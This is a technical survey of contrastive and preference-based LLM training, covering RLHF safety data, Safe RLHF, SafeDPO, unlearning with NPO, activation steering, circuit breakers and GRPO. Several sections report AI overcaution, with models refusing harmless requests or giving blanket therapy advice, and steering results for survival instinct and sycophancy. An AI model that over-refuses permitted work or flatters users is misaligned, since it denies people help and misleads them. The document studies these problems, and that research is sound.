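Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the rejected one. The helpfulness task produced about 118,000 comparisons and the harmlessness task about 44,000.

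A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa, as we should expect if the two kinds of data reward opposite things. A model trained on helpfulness prefers a complete plan for a bank robbery to a refusal, and a model trained on harmlessness prefers "I can't answer that" to a good answer. Preference models trained on a mixture could learn both, and larger models did better on both at once and depended less on the exact proportions.

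Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to balance in reinforcement learning. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that these policies scored near the top on harmlessness but could still become more helpful. To refuse, a model only has to recognise a harmful request, so it learns refusal sooner than it learns to be helpful.

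The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this worse. Workers picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from it, so later turns mostly compared one bad response with another. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but very few good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues would have preferred replies that explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advise others to have workers choose the better response instead. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic later replaced the human harmlessness comparisons with a model's judgements.

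### A separate score for harm

When one label has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, workers must decide how much harm outweighs a given amount of help. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers rank the same responses separately for each quality. Workers agreed on 69% of the helpfulness comparisons and 67% of the harmlessness comparisons, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

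The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C, whose score should be high for harmful responses. Its loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ · C₁) − log σ(s₂ · C₂),

where response 1 is the more harmful of the two, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison, which leaves the level of the scores free. The other two terms fix the level by putting unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, much as noise-contrastive estimation fixes the level that InfoNCE leaves open.

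*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a comparison forces the cost model to score one of two harmless responses as worse. It gives two examples of safe responses that the cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. The objection holds for the comparison term, but the full loss allows two responses to have different costs and both be scored as safe, which means a cost below zero. Costs of −1 and −3 give a loss of 0.49, while costs of 1 and −1, with the same difference, give 1.75. Cost models still make mistakes, however. One that Dai and colleagues trained on the data from all their rounds got about 14% of its safe-or-unsafe classifications wrong.

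Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The training objective is the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once the policy is safe enough, so that training can focus on helpfulness again. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and the values in between still did worse than the adaptive weight.

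Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model, adding prompts that had provoked harmful answers from the second round on. The share of responses to the test prompts that human workers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca to 2.45% after the third round. The model's helpfulness rating also rose, by enough for the model to win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca, so it is unlikely that it simply refused everything. However, they did not report how often it refused harmless requests.

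The average cost can also be acceptable when a few responses are very harmful. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the condition holds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address this problem. HC-RLHF requires the policy to be safe with high statistical confidence, and RAD places a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

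### Reordering the pairs

Safe RLHF trains two extra networks and then runs reinforcement learning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, avoid both by changing the data. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the method swaps the two, so the safe response always wins. It then applies the DPO loss with an added margin Δ on pairs of one safe and one unsafe response:

L = −log σ(r̂_c − r̂_r − Δ).

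When the two implicit rewards are equal, an ordinary pair has a weight of 0.5, while a mixed pair with a margin of Δ = 2 has a weight of 0.88. Training therefore pushes the safe and unsafe responses apart more strongly and for longer. *BSO* (2026) criticises the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective, while *SafeDPO* presents it as a way to strengthen safety without changing the ideal solution.

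Kim and colleagues report almost 100% safe responses on a dataset of 30,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project, but "at the cost of conservativeness". Swapping makes conservativeness likely because the unsafe response to a harmful request is often the more helpful one, so most swaps teach the model to prefer the less helpful answer. Swapping also adds no pairs in which a refusal is the rejected response.

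In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) give another reason to avoid separate reward and cost models when training robots: the models' errors build up over a long task. They train the policy directly on comparisons, using the contrastive preference learning loss, and on labels that mark single clips as safe or unsafe.

DPO still has its usual problems when trained on safety pairs. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) took its chosen responses from a safer model and its rejected ones from the model to be repaired. DPO alone made the model safer but its text worse. Training it to imitate the safer model kept the text fluent but improved safety little. Using the two methods in sequence made the model safer and kept its text fluent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*,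 trace overfitting in safety training to an imbalance in how well the model understands the two responses in a pair. Their variant of DPO adjusts how strongly it optimizes each response accordingly, which resembles the rebalancing that others use against likelihood displacement.

### Pairs that teach a character

A refusal can be curt, kind or sarcastic, and safety labels do not distinguish between these. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) use pairs of responses to teach a model the manner of its answers. They describe a character in about ten first-person sentences, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in character with the description in view, which gives the chosen responses. The model being trained answers the same prompts without the description, which gives the rejected ones. After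 DPO on these pairs, the model writes 10,000 texts about its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on them.

Researchers trained three small models on 11 characters each, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B replied only that it couldn't help. The loving version suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

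To test how deep the change went, the researchers started a conversation with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue it. They then used a classifier to identify the intended character. Its score for Llama, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages. The scores for the other two models rose from 0.66 to 0.86 and from 0.84 to 0.95. Training each model to imitate its own texts thus made the character more stable than DPO on the pairs alone.

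Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on general ability, except with the malicious character, whose description includes an instruction to give misleading answers. But in their results for Qwen 2.5 7B with a character devoted to human flourishing, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and rose from 59.5% to 70.2% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Both changes are several times the margin of error. The chosen and rejected responses come from different models, so the trained model may learn other habits of the teacher along with the character, as in the data of Curci and colleagues.

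### Bad examples alone

Sometimes a developer has examples only of text that the model should not produce, such as private data it has memorised. The aim of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on this text. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and minimises log π(y | x) on the unwanted text.

This loss has no lower limit, and it keeps changing the weights after the model has forgotten the text. Unlikely text gets a larger gradient, so the gradient is close to its maximum when the model already gives the text almost no probability. These continued changes also damage the rest of the model's behaviour. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse. In the paper's tests, the quality of forgetting improved briefly, then both it and the model's general usefulness dropped,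 and the model wrote gibberish.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the chosen response:

L = −(2/β) · log σ( −β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] ).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the term that NCA applies to rejected responses. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

W = 2 π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β).

The table gives this weight for β = 0.1.

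| Log-ratio of policy to reference model | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.54 |
| −30 | 1 | 0.09 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.01 |

The reference model now provides a stopping point, because comparing against it shows how far the text's probability has already fallen. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

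The NPO paper tested the method on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model was first trained on all of them and then had to forget some. It passed if a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from those of a model trained only on the remaining authors. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only variants of NPO passed. At 10%, the only method that both passed and kept the model useful was NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors. With more weight on the ordinary training, this combination also passed at 50% and 90%.

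Training on the text to be kept also improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes a fluent answer with wrong details, as would a model never trained on text about the author. Methods that instead train the model to say "I don't know" also make it give this reply to questions about common knowledge, which is the unlearning version of over-refusal.

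A model can pass such a test and still hold the information. In late 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of models that had gone through unlearning, including with NPO, to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. Models unlearned with methods that also protect general usefulness retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Those methods change the weights so little that rounding can undo the change. NPO's gentle updates, which prevent collapse, may therefore also leave much of the knowledge in place.

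### Subtracting activations

All these methods compare what a model writes, but researchers can also compare its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. If we average the activations over examples of a behaviour and subtract the average over examples of its opposite, we get a direction that points towards the behaviour.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and a model reads a flattering and a frank answer to each of two questions.

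| | Flattering | Frank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Question 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Average | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |

The second number depends on the question, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. The resulting direction, (2, 0), can be found and used without training. Adding it to the activations while the model writes should make the model more flattering, and subtracting it should make the model franker. The inner product of new activations with this direction measures how flattering a text is.

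The subtraction cancels only what the two sides share. If the flattering answers also used more exclamation marks, and these raised the second number by 2, the average difference would be (2, 2), and the supposed flattery direction would reflect punctuation as much as flattery.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) keep the two sides of each pair as similar as possible. Both sides contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter, A or B, with one letter matching the behaviour. They average the difference in activations at that letter over many questions, multiply it by a chosen factor, and add it to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt. An earlier method used a single pair, which gives a much noisier direction.

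The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unchanged | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The method works well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others. When Panickssery and colleagues tested it on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the score fell slightly whether they added the vector or subtracted it. They did find an effect in free-form answers. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so they used moderate ones.

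Even these closely matched pairs differ in an obvious surface feature, the answer letter (A or B). In every dataset, the activations split into two groups by letter. The letter's contribution to the direction cancels only if A and B are the matching answer equally often. In the middle layers, the activations also separated by behaviour, which is better evidence that the direction captures more than the letter.

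An average can also hide inputs on which a vector has no effect or a harmful one. In the example above, the difference was 3 for one question and 1 for the other. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input separately and found that it varied widely. For some behaviours, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on a large share of inputs. Surface biases, such as the position of the answer, explained part of the variation.

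Maiya and colleagues compared steering with their character training. A judge model found the trained models' answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% of comparisons with Llama, 82% with Gemma and 94% with Qwen. The judge had also written the chosen responses, which may have biased it towards the trained models. But the difference is easy to see in their example of a sarcastic reply about vaccines, where the steered model broke into long strings of capitals and hyphens.

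### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the procedure, so the user only has to describe a trait in words. Traits in the study included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reuses the method and describes its steps. The model answers a set of questions under some system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. A judge model keeps the answers that show the trait or its absence as intended. Subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other gives a vector for each layer.

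The uses Lambert lists include subtracting the vector during a conversation to weaken the trait, and measuring along it to detect when a model's behaviour is shifting. The vectors can also screen training data. According to The Decoder, they identified examples in a collection of real conversations that promote a bad trait but that a judge model had not flagged.

Developers can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during training to keep the model from learning that trait, which *Persona vectors* calls preventative steering. In the two-number example, suppose a model's activations are at (1, 2) and some training answers are flattering, so that reproducing them requires (3, 2). Ordinary training would change the weights until they produce the extra 2. If the developers add (2, 0) from outside, the activations are already at (3, 2), so training doesn't push the weights in that direction.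 When the developers remove the vector after training, the activations return to (1, 2).

Advocates of preventative persona steering recommend it because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, point out that earlier checks had measured only ability. In November 2026, they tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on three models and three safety benchmarks. Steering changed how often the models refused, by an amount that depended on the trait. Neither vector was meant to affect refusals, so we can't assume that steering one trait leaves others unchanged.

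*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the same idea to hundreds of characters. Their vectors differ mainly along one line, which runs from the model's usual assistant persona to roles far from it. Models can drift along this line during a conversation, and some of their harmful or bizarre answers come after such drift. The paper proposes changing the activations only when they leave their normal range along the line, and moving them back to the edge of that range. This reduced the harmful answers without loss of ability. Because the correction isn't applied in ordinary conversations, it should also distort fewer answers than a vector that is always added.

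### Contrast without labels

Every direction so far required someone to label which examples were good. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction for truth without such labels, since people may not know the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each yes-or-no question with both "Yes" and "No", so one of the two versions must be true and the other false.

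A small classifier reads the activations and gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Its loss for the pair is

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A classifier that always answers 0.5 would satisfy it, which is another form of collapse. The second term prevents this by making the loss 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.5, compared with 0.01 at 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is also 0.01 at 0.1 and 0.9, so the method can separate true statements from false ones but cannot tell which group is the true one. Across six models and ten datasets, the classifier was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

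The most obvious difference between the two versions is the word "Yes" or "No". Contrast-consistent search removes it by subtracting the average activations of all "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and doing the same for "No". The method relies on knowledge being the next most prominent difference, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that another feature could be more prominent. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the loss equally well. When they added one of two random words to each text, the resulting classifier often detected that word instead of the answer. This is the same problem as the colour shortcut, but it is harder to fix here because without labels nobody can check which feature the classifier has found.

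### Circuit breakers

The last method trains the model to change its activations instead of adding a vector to them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) observe that a refusal protects only the beginning of an answer, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. They therefore retrain the model so that the activations behind harmful text no longer produce it, however the user elicited them.

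The training data has two parts. One contains harmful answers, often with the request removed so that the model does not refuse. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, proper refusals. Let h be the original model's activations on a text and h′ those of the model in training. The loss is

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖h − h′‖ on ordinary text.

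The first term rotates the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. If h = (3, 4), then h′ = (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with h and a high loss, while h′ = (4, −3) has a cosine of zero and no loss. The second term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. It has the same role as the reference model in DPO, but it constrains activations instead of probabilities. The weight c₁ starts at its full value and falls by half during training, while c₂ rises from zero until the two are equal.

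The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so an interrupted answer may turn into nonsense. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting the interruption from the activations and showing the user a message.

The developers measured how often models complied with harmful requests in ten settings, nine of which involved an attack. The average fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Scores on MT-Bench hardly changed, whereas an earlier Mistral model trained against one attack had lost over a fifth of its score. The developers produced these figures themselves and tested only single exchanges, and later researchers have disputed how well the protection holds. Models trained on one category of harm resisted requests in that category best, and training on broad categories carried over to others better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

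The method increased over-refusal. On ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama's from 2.2% to 6.2%, even though the training data included harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the same two sets of text, without changing the model's weights. The classifier checked the activations at every token and stopped the answer if any of them looked harmful. With its threshold set to give about the same rate of over-refusal, average compliance over five of the settings was 14.3% for Mistral and 6.8% for Llama, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for the retrained models. The attackers in this test did not know about the classifier, so it might do worse against attackers who did.

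## Right and wrong attempts in reinforcement learning, 2024 to today

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, so nobody has to judge which of two answers is better. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code on a set of tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts such problems, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem.

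### Grading attempts against each other

A right answer to an easy problem deserves less credit than a right answer to a hard one. PPO allows for this with a second network, often as large as the policy, that predicts the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to avoid that network. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and uses their average reward in place of the prediction. The advantage of attempt i is

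A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58.

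| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all the attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

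The first version of GRPO sampled 64 attempts per question and scored them with a learned reward model instead of a checker. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### The contrast inside GRPO

Let g be the gradient of an attempt's log-probability. In a group of G attempts with m right and n wrong, the advantages are √(n/m) and −√(m/n), so the update simplifies to

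(1/G) Σ A_i g_i = (√(mn)/G) · (average g of the right attempts − average g of the wrong ones).

The factor √(mn)/G is the standard deviation in the last column of the table. GRPO thus contrasts right attempts with wrong ones and gives the most weight to problems the model solves about half the time.

The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over all pairs of one right and one wrong attempt (12 pairs in the example). *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this to prove that, if GRPO runs without clipping, a safeguard described below, its gradient differs from DPO's only in the positive weights placed on such pairs. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks once the policy has the pair in the right order, while GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight.

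The comparison also works with rewards other than 0 and 1. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out that an attempt's reward minus the group's mean equals the sum of its differences from the other rewards, divided by the group size G. In the example, a right attempt's reward is 1 higher than those of six others, so it exceeds the mean by 6/8, or 0.75. For tasks without a checker, the researchers use a language model to judge the answers. They turn its judgements into ranges of plausible rewards and give less weight to comparisons that involve wide ranges.

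### Two attempts per problem

Lambert explains that developers usually run GRPO with many attempts per problem because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO works because it contrasts right and wrong attempts, and that a precise estimate of the average reward matters little. If so, two attempts per problem should be enough. When one is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. When both are right or both are wrong, their advantages are zero.

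The estimate from a single pair is crude, but its errors average out over many pairs. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a right attempt has a wrong partner with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. At p = 0.25 this is 0.75, compared with 1.73 in a large group. For both right and wrong attempts, the average advantage in a pair is the large-group value multiplied by √(p(1 − p)).

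The researchers trained three small models on mathematics with groups of 2 and 16 attempts. With groups of 2, the models kept 98.1% of the average performance they reached with groups of 16 on five benchmarks, using 12.5% of the attempts and 21% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.2% on a 500-problem MATH test after 2.4 hours of training, compared with 75.9% after 9.3 hours. The largest loss was on AIME 2025, a hard competition, where one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 46.8% of the problems within 32 tries instead of 56.4%.

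Small groups are at a disadvantage on hard problems, where right attempts are rare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two when the model succeeds 30–70% of the time. At a success rate of 5%, a pair contains one right and one wrong attempt only 9.5% of the time, whereas a group of 16 contains at least one right attempt 56% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that eight pairs spread over training are as likely to include a success as one group of 16. This is true when the total number of attempts is the same, but in their main test, training with pairs used only an eighth as many attempts as training with groups of 16.

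They also suggest that contrast helps because two attempts by one model at one problem have much in common, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels shared noise. But if the two gradients are equally noisy, their difference is less noisy than a single gradient only when their correlation is above 0.5.

### Where the likeness to DPO ends

Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, GRPO trains on the model's current mistakes, and the numbers of positives and negatives vary from group to group.

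GRPO also limits each update by clipping. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and ignores any further gain once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. For example, a token in a right attempt gets no further push once its probability has risen from 0.5 to above 0.6. If developers make only one update per batch of attempts, as DeepSeek did, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) leaves clipping out of its analysis for this reason.

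A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem is wrong regardless of what it is compared with, whereas a response in a preference pair is rejected only relative to the other response. Positive examples can be less reliable than negative ones, because checking only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct one.

### What the wrong attempts contribute

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested each half of the contrast separately by training models on only the right or only the wrong attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

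| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right attempts at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never received credit for a right answer did almost as well as GRPO with one try, and better with 256. Training on right attempts alone improved the first try but left the model with fewer problems it could solve at all. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 3.3 points is a single problem.)

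Suppose a solution can continue in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. A and B are valid, and C is a mistake. Rewarding an attempt that used A raises A's raw score and lowers the scores of B and C. Penalising an attempt that used C lowers C's raw score and raises those of A and B in proportion to their probabilities.

| After a step of size 1 | A (valid) | B (valid) | C (mistake) |
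|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Penalise C | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Both steps bring A to 0.68, but the reward step does so partly by lowering B, the other valid method. Over many training steps, such rewards concentrate the model on a few solutions.

Training only on bad text usually ruins a model, as gradient ascent does in unlearning. Here the model generates its own negatives, so once a mistake becomes rare, the model seldom produces it and training stops penalizing it. The method also relies on the model already giving good answers some probability, because penalizing wrong answers cannot steer it toward a solution it has no chance of producing. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong in mathematics.

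### Squeezing and rare right answers

A penalty can also make a model's output less varied. In the example, B gained almost nothing from the penalty on C because nearly all the freed probability went to A, which was already the most likely. This is a mild case of the squeezing effect Ren and Sutherland described in DPO. GRPO is also susceptible to it, because a rare wrong token, when sampled, is pushed down harder than a common one.

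Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, attribute GRPO's weak results over many tries to squeezing. They trained two Qwen models on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems and tested them on five sets of competition problems. On average across the sets, the smaller model solved 40.0% within 128 tries before GRPO and 36.0–37.3% afterwards. The larger model improved from 34.7% to 47.3–50.7%, so GRPO does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Training used both right and wrong attempts, so the smaller model's decline may come more from rewarding the right ones than from penalising the wrong ones, as Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests.

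Their remedy alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model imitates a sample of its own attempts, favouring unlikely ones even if they are wrong. (Ren and Sutherland similarly had models imitate rejected responses before DPO.) The remedy raised the smaller model's average to 42.0–45.3%. For the larger model, it beat GRPO with two of the three training sets. With the third, the model solved fewer problems within 128 tries, and its single-try accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 17.4% to 8.9%.

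He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied the right attempts instead. They used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so wrong proofs aren't counted as right. Training improved success within 16 tries, but with hundreds of tries the trained model did worse than the original. The researchers ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them, and found that GRPO had rarely made the least likely ones more likely. Those proofs matter most for success over many tries, because a proof with a probability of 1 in 500 is unlikely to appear in one try but likely to appear at least once in 500.

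They therefore lowered the reward of a right attempt according to its rank among the G attempts, counting from 0 for the most probable:

r = 1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G.

Wrong attempts still receive 0. Suppose the two right attempts in the group of eight are the most and the least probable. The most probable one then receives a reward of 0.75 and an advantage of 1.42, and the least probable one receives a reward of 0.97 and an advantage of 2.00. Both advantages would otherwise be 1.73.

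Making several updates on each batch also helped, because likely proofs reach the clipping limit first and the later updates then reinforce the rare ones. Over one pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model proved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and GRPO with both changes and a stronger KL penalty 8,065. Success with only one or two attempts fell slightly, however. *F-GRPO* (2026), which also aims to preserve rare correct answers, reports no such drop on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.0% to 15.9% with one attempt and from 29.0% to 34.6% with 32.

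*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) attributes GRPO's weak exploration to the equal total weight it gives right and wrong attempts. In every group, the positive and negative advantages have the same total magnitude (3.46 in the example), regardless of what the model most needs to learn.

### Learning only from the winners

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, which is impractical for an agent working on a live computer system. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) instead stores recent attempts in a buffer, draws a few at random, possibly from different tasks, and trains the model to imitate the best of them. The method does not directly train the model away from the losing attempts, and it ignores how far the winners beat them. But losing attempts stay in the buffer, so later draws can still compare other attempts with them.

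Imitating the best one or two of five attempts worked about as well as GRPO and PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Imitating the best three made training collapse after the success rate reached about 40%. At that rate, five random attempts include fewer than three successes 68% of the time, and in those cases the model also imitates failures. On Search-R1, a test of answering questions with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 35.5% accuracy, compared with published results of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO.

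These results show that lowering the probability of wrong attempts is not essential for good average accuracy. They don't contradict the finding that training on right attempts alone reduces diversity, because the language model tests did not measure success over many tries.

Methods that use only the order of rewards can favor a worse option when rewards are noisy. In a simple choice task, one option had an average reward of 10, and the other averaged zero but varied enormously. As the variation grew, DPO and Follow the Winners, which use only the order, drifted away from the better option because a widely varying reward wins many comparisons. GRPO, which uses the size of rewards, kept choosing the better option if its learning rate was low enough. When rewards had extreme outliers, however, GRPO became unstable and the two ranking methods did not.

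### Contrast as a reward for embeddings

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, take this approach back to representation learning. A language model first writes a short analysis of a text, and the average of its internal activations over the text and the analysis becomes the embedding. For each search query, the model writes several analyses of a matching document and one of each non-matching document. The main reward for analysis k of the matching document is

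R_k = sim(query, matching document with analysis k) − Σ sim(query, non-matching document),

where sim is cosine similarity. Further terms reward agreement among the analyses and penalise similarity to other queries' documents. GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, then makes the better analyses more likely.

Under the published formulas, however, the negatives have no effect. Suppose two analyses have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the query, and the non-matching documents' similarities add up to 0.5. The rewards are 0.3 and 0.1, and subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.1 and −0.1. If the non-matching documents' total were 0.9, the rewards would be −0.1 and −0.3, but the advantages would be the same. The penalty for other queries' documents cancels in the same way. Only similarity to the query and agreement among the analyses guide training, unless the code differs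 from the formulas.

The table gives average scores on MTEB, a collection of 56 embedding tests.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with analysis | InfoNCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.3 | 32.9 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.3 | 41.5 | 47.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.5 | 46.9 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

GRACE beat ordinary contrastive training with InfoNCE by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Writing an analysis improved the untrained models by a similar amount, 1.4 to 2.6 points, so GRACE's advantage may come more from the analysis than from the reward. Sun and colleagues report that the trained models also keep their general abilities. A person can read the analysis behind each embedding, but the model has to write one for every item it embeds.
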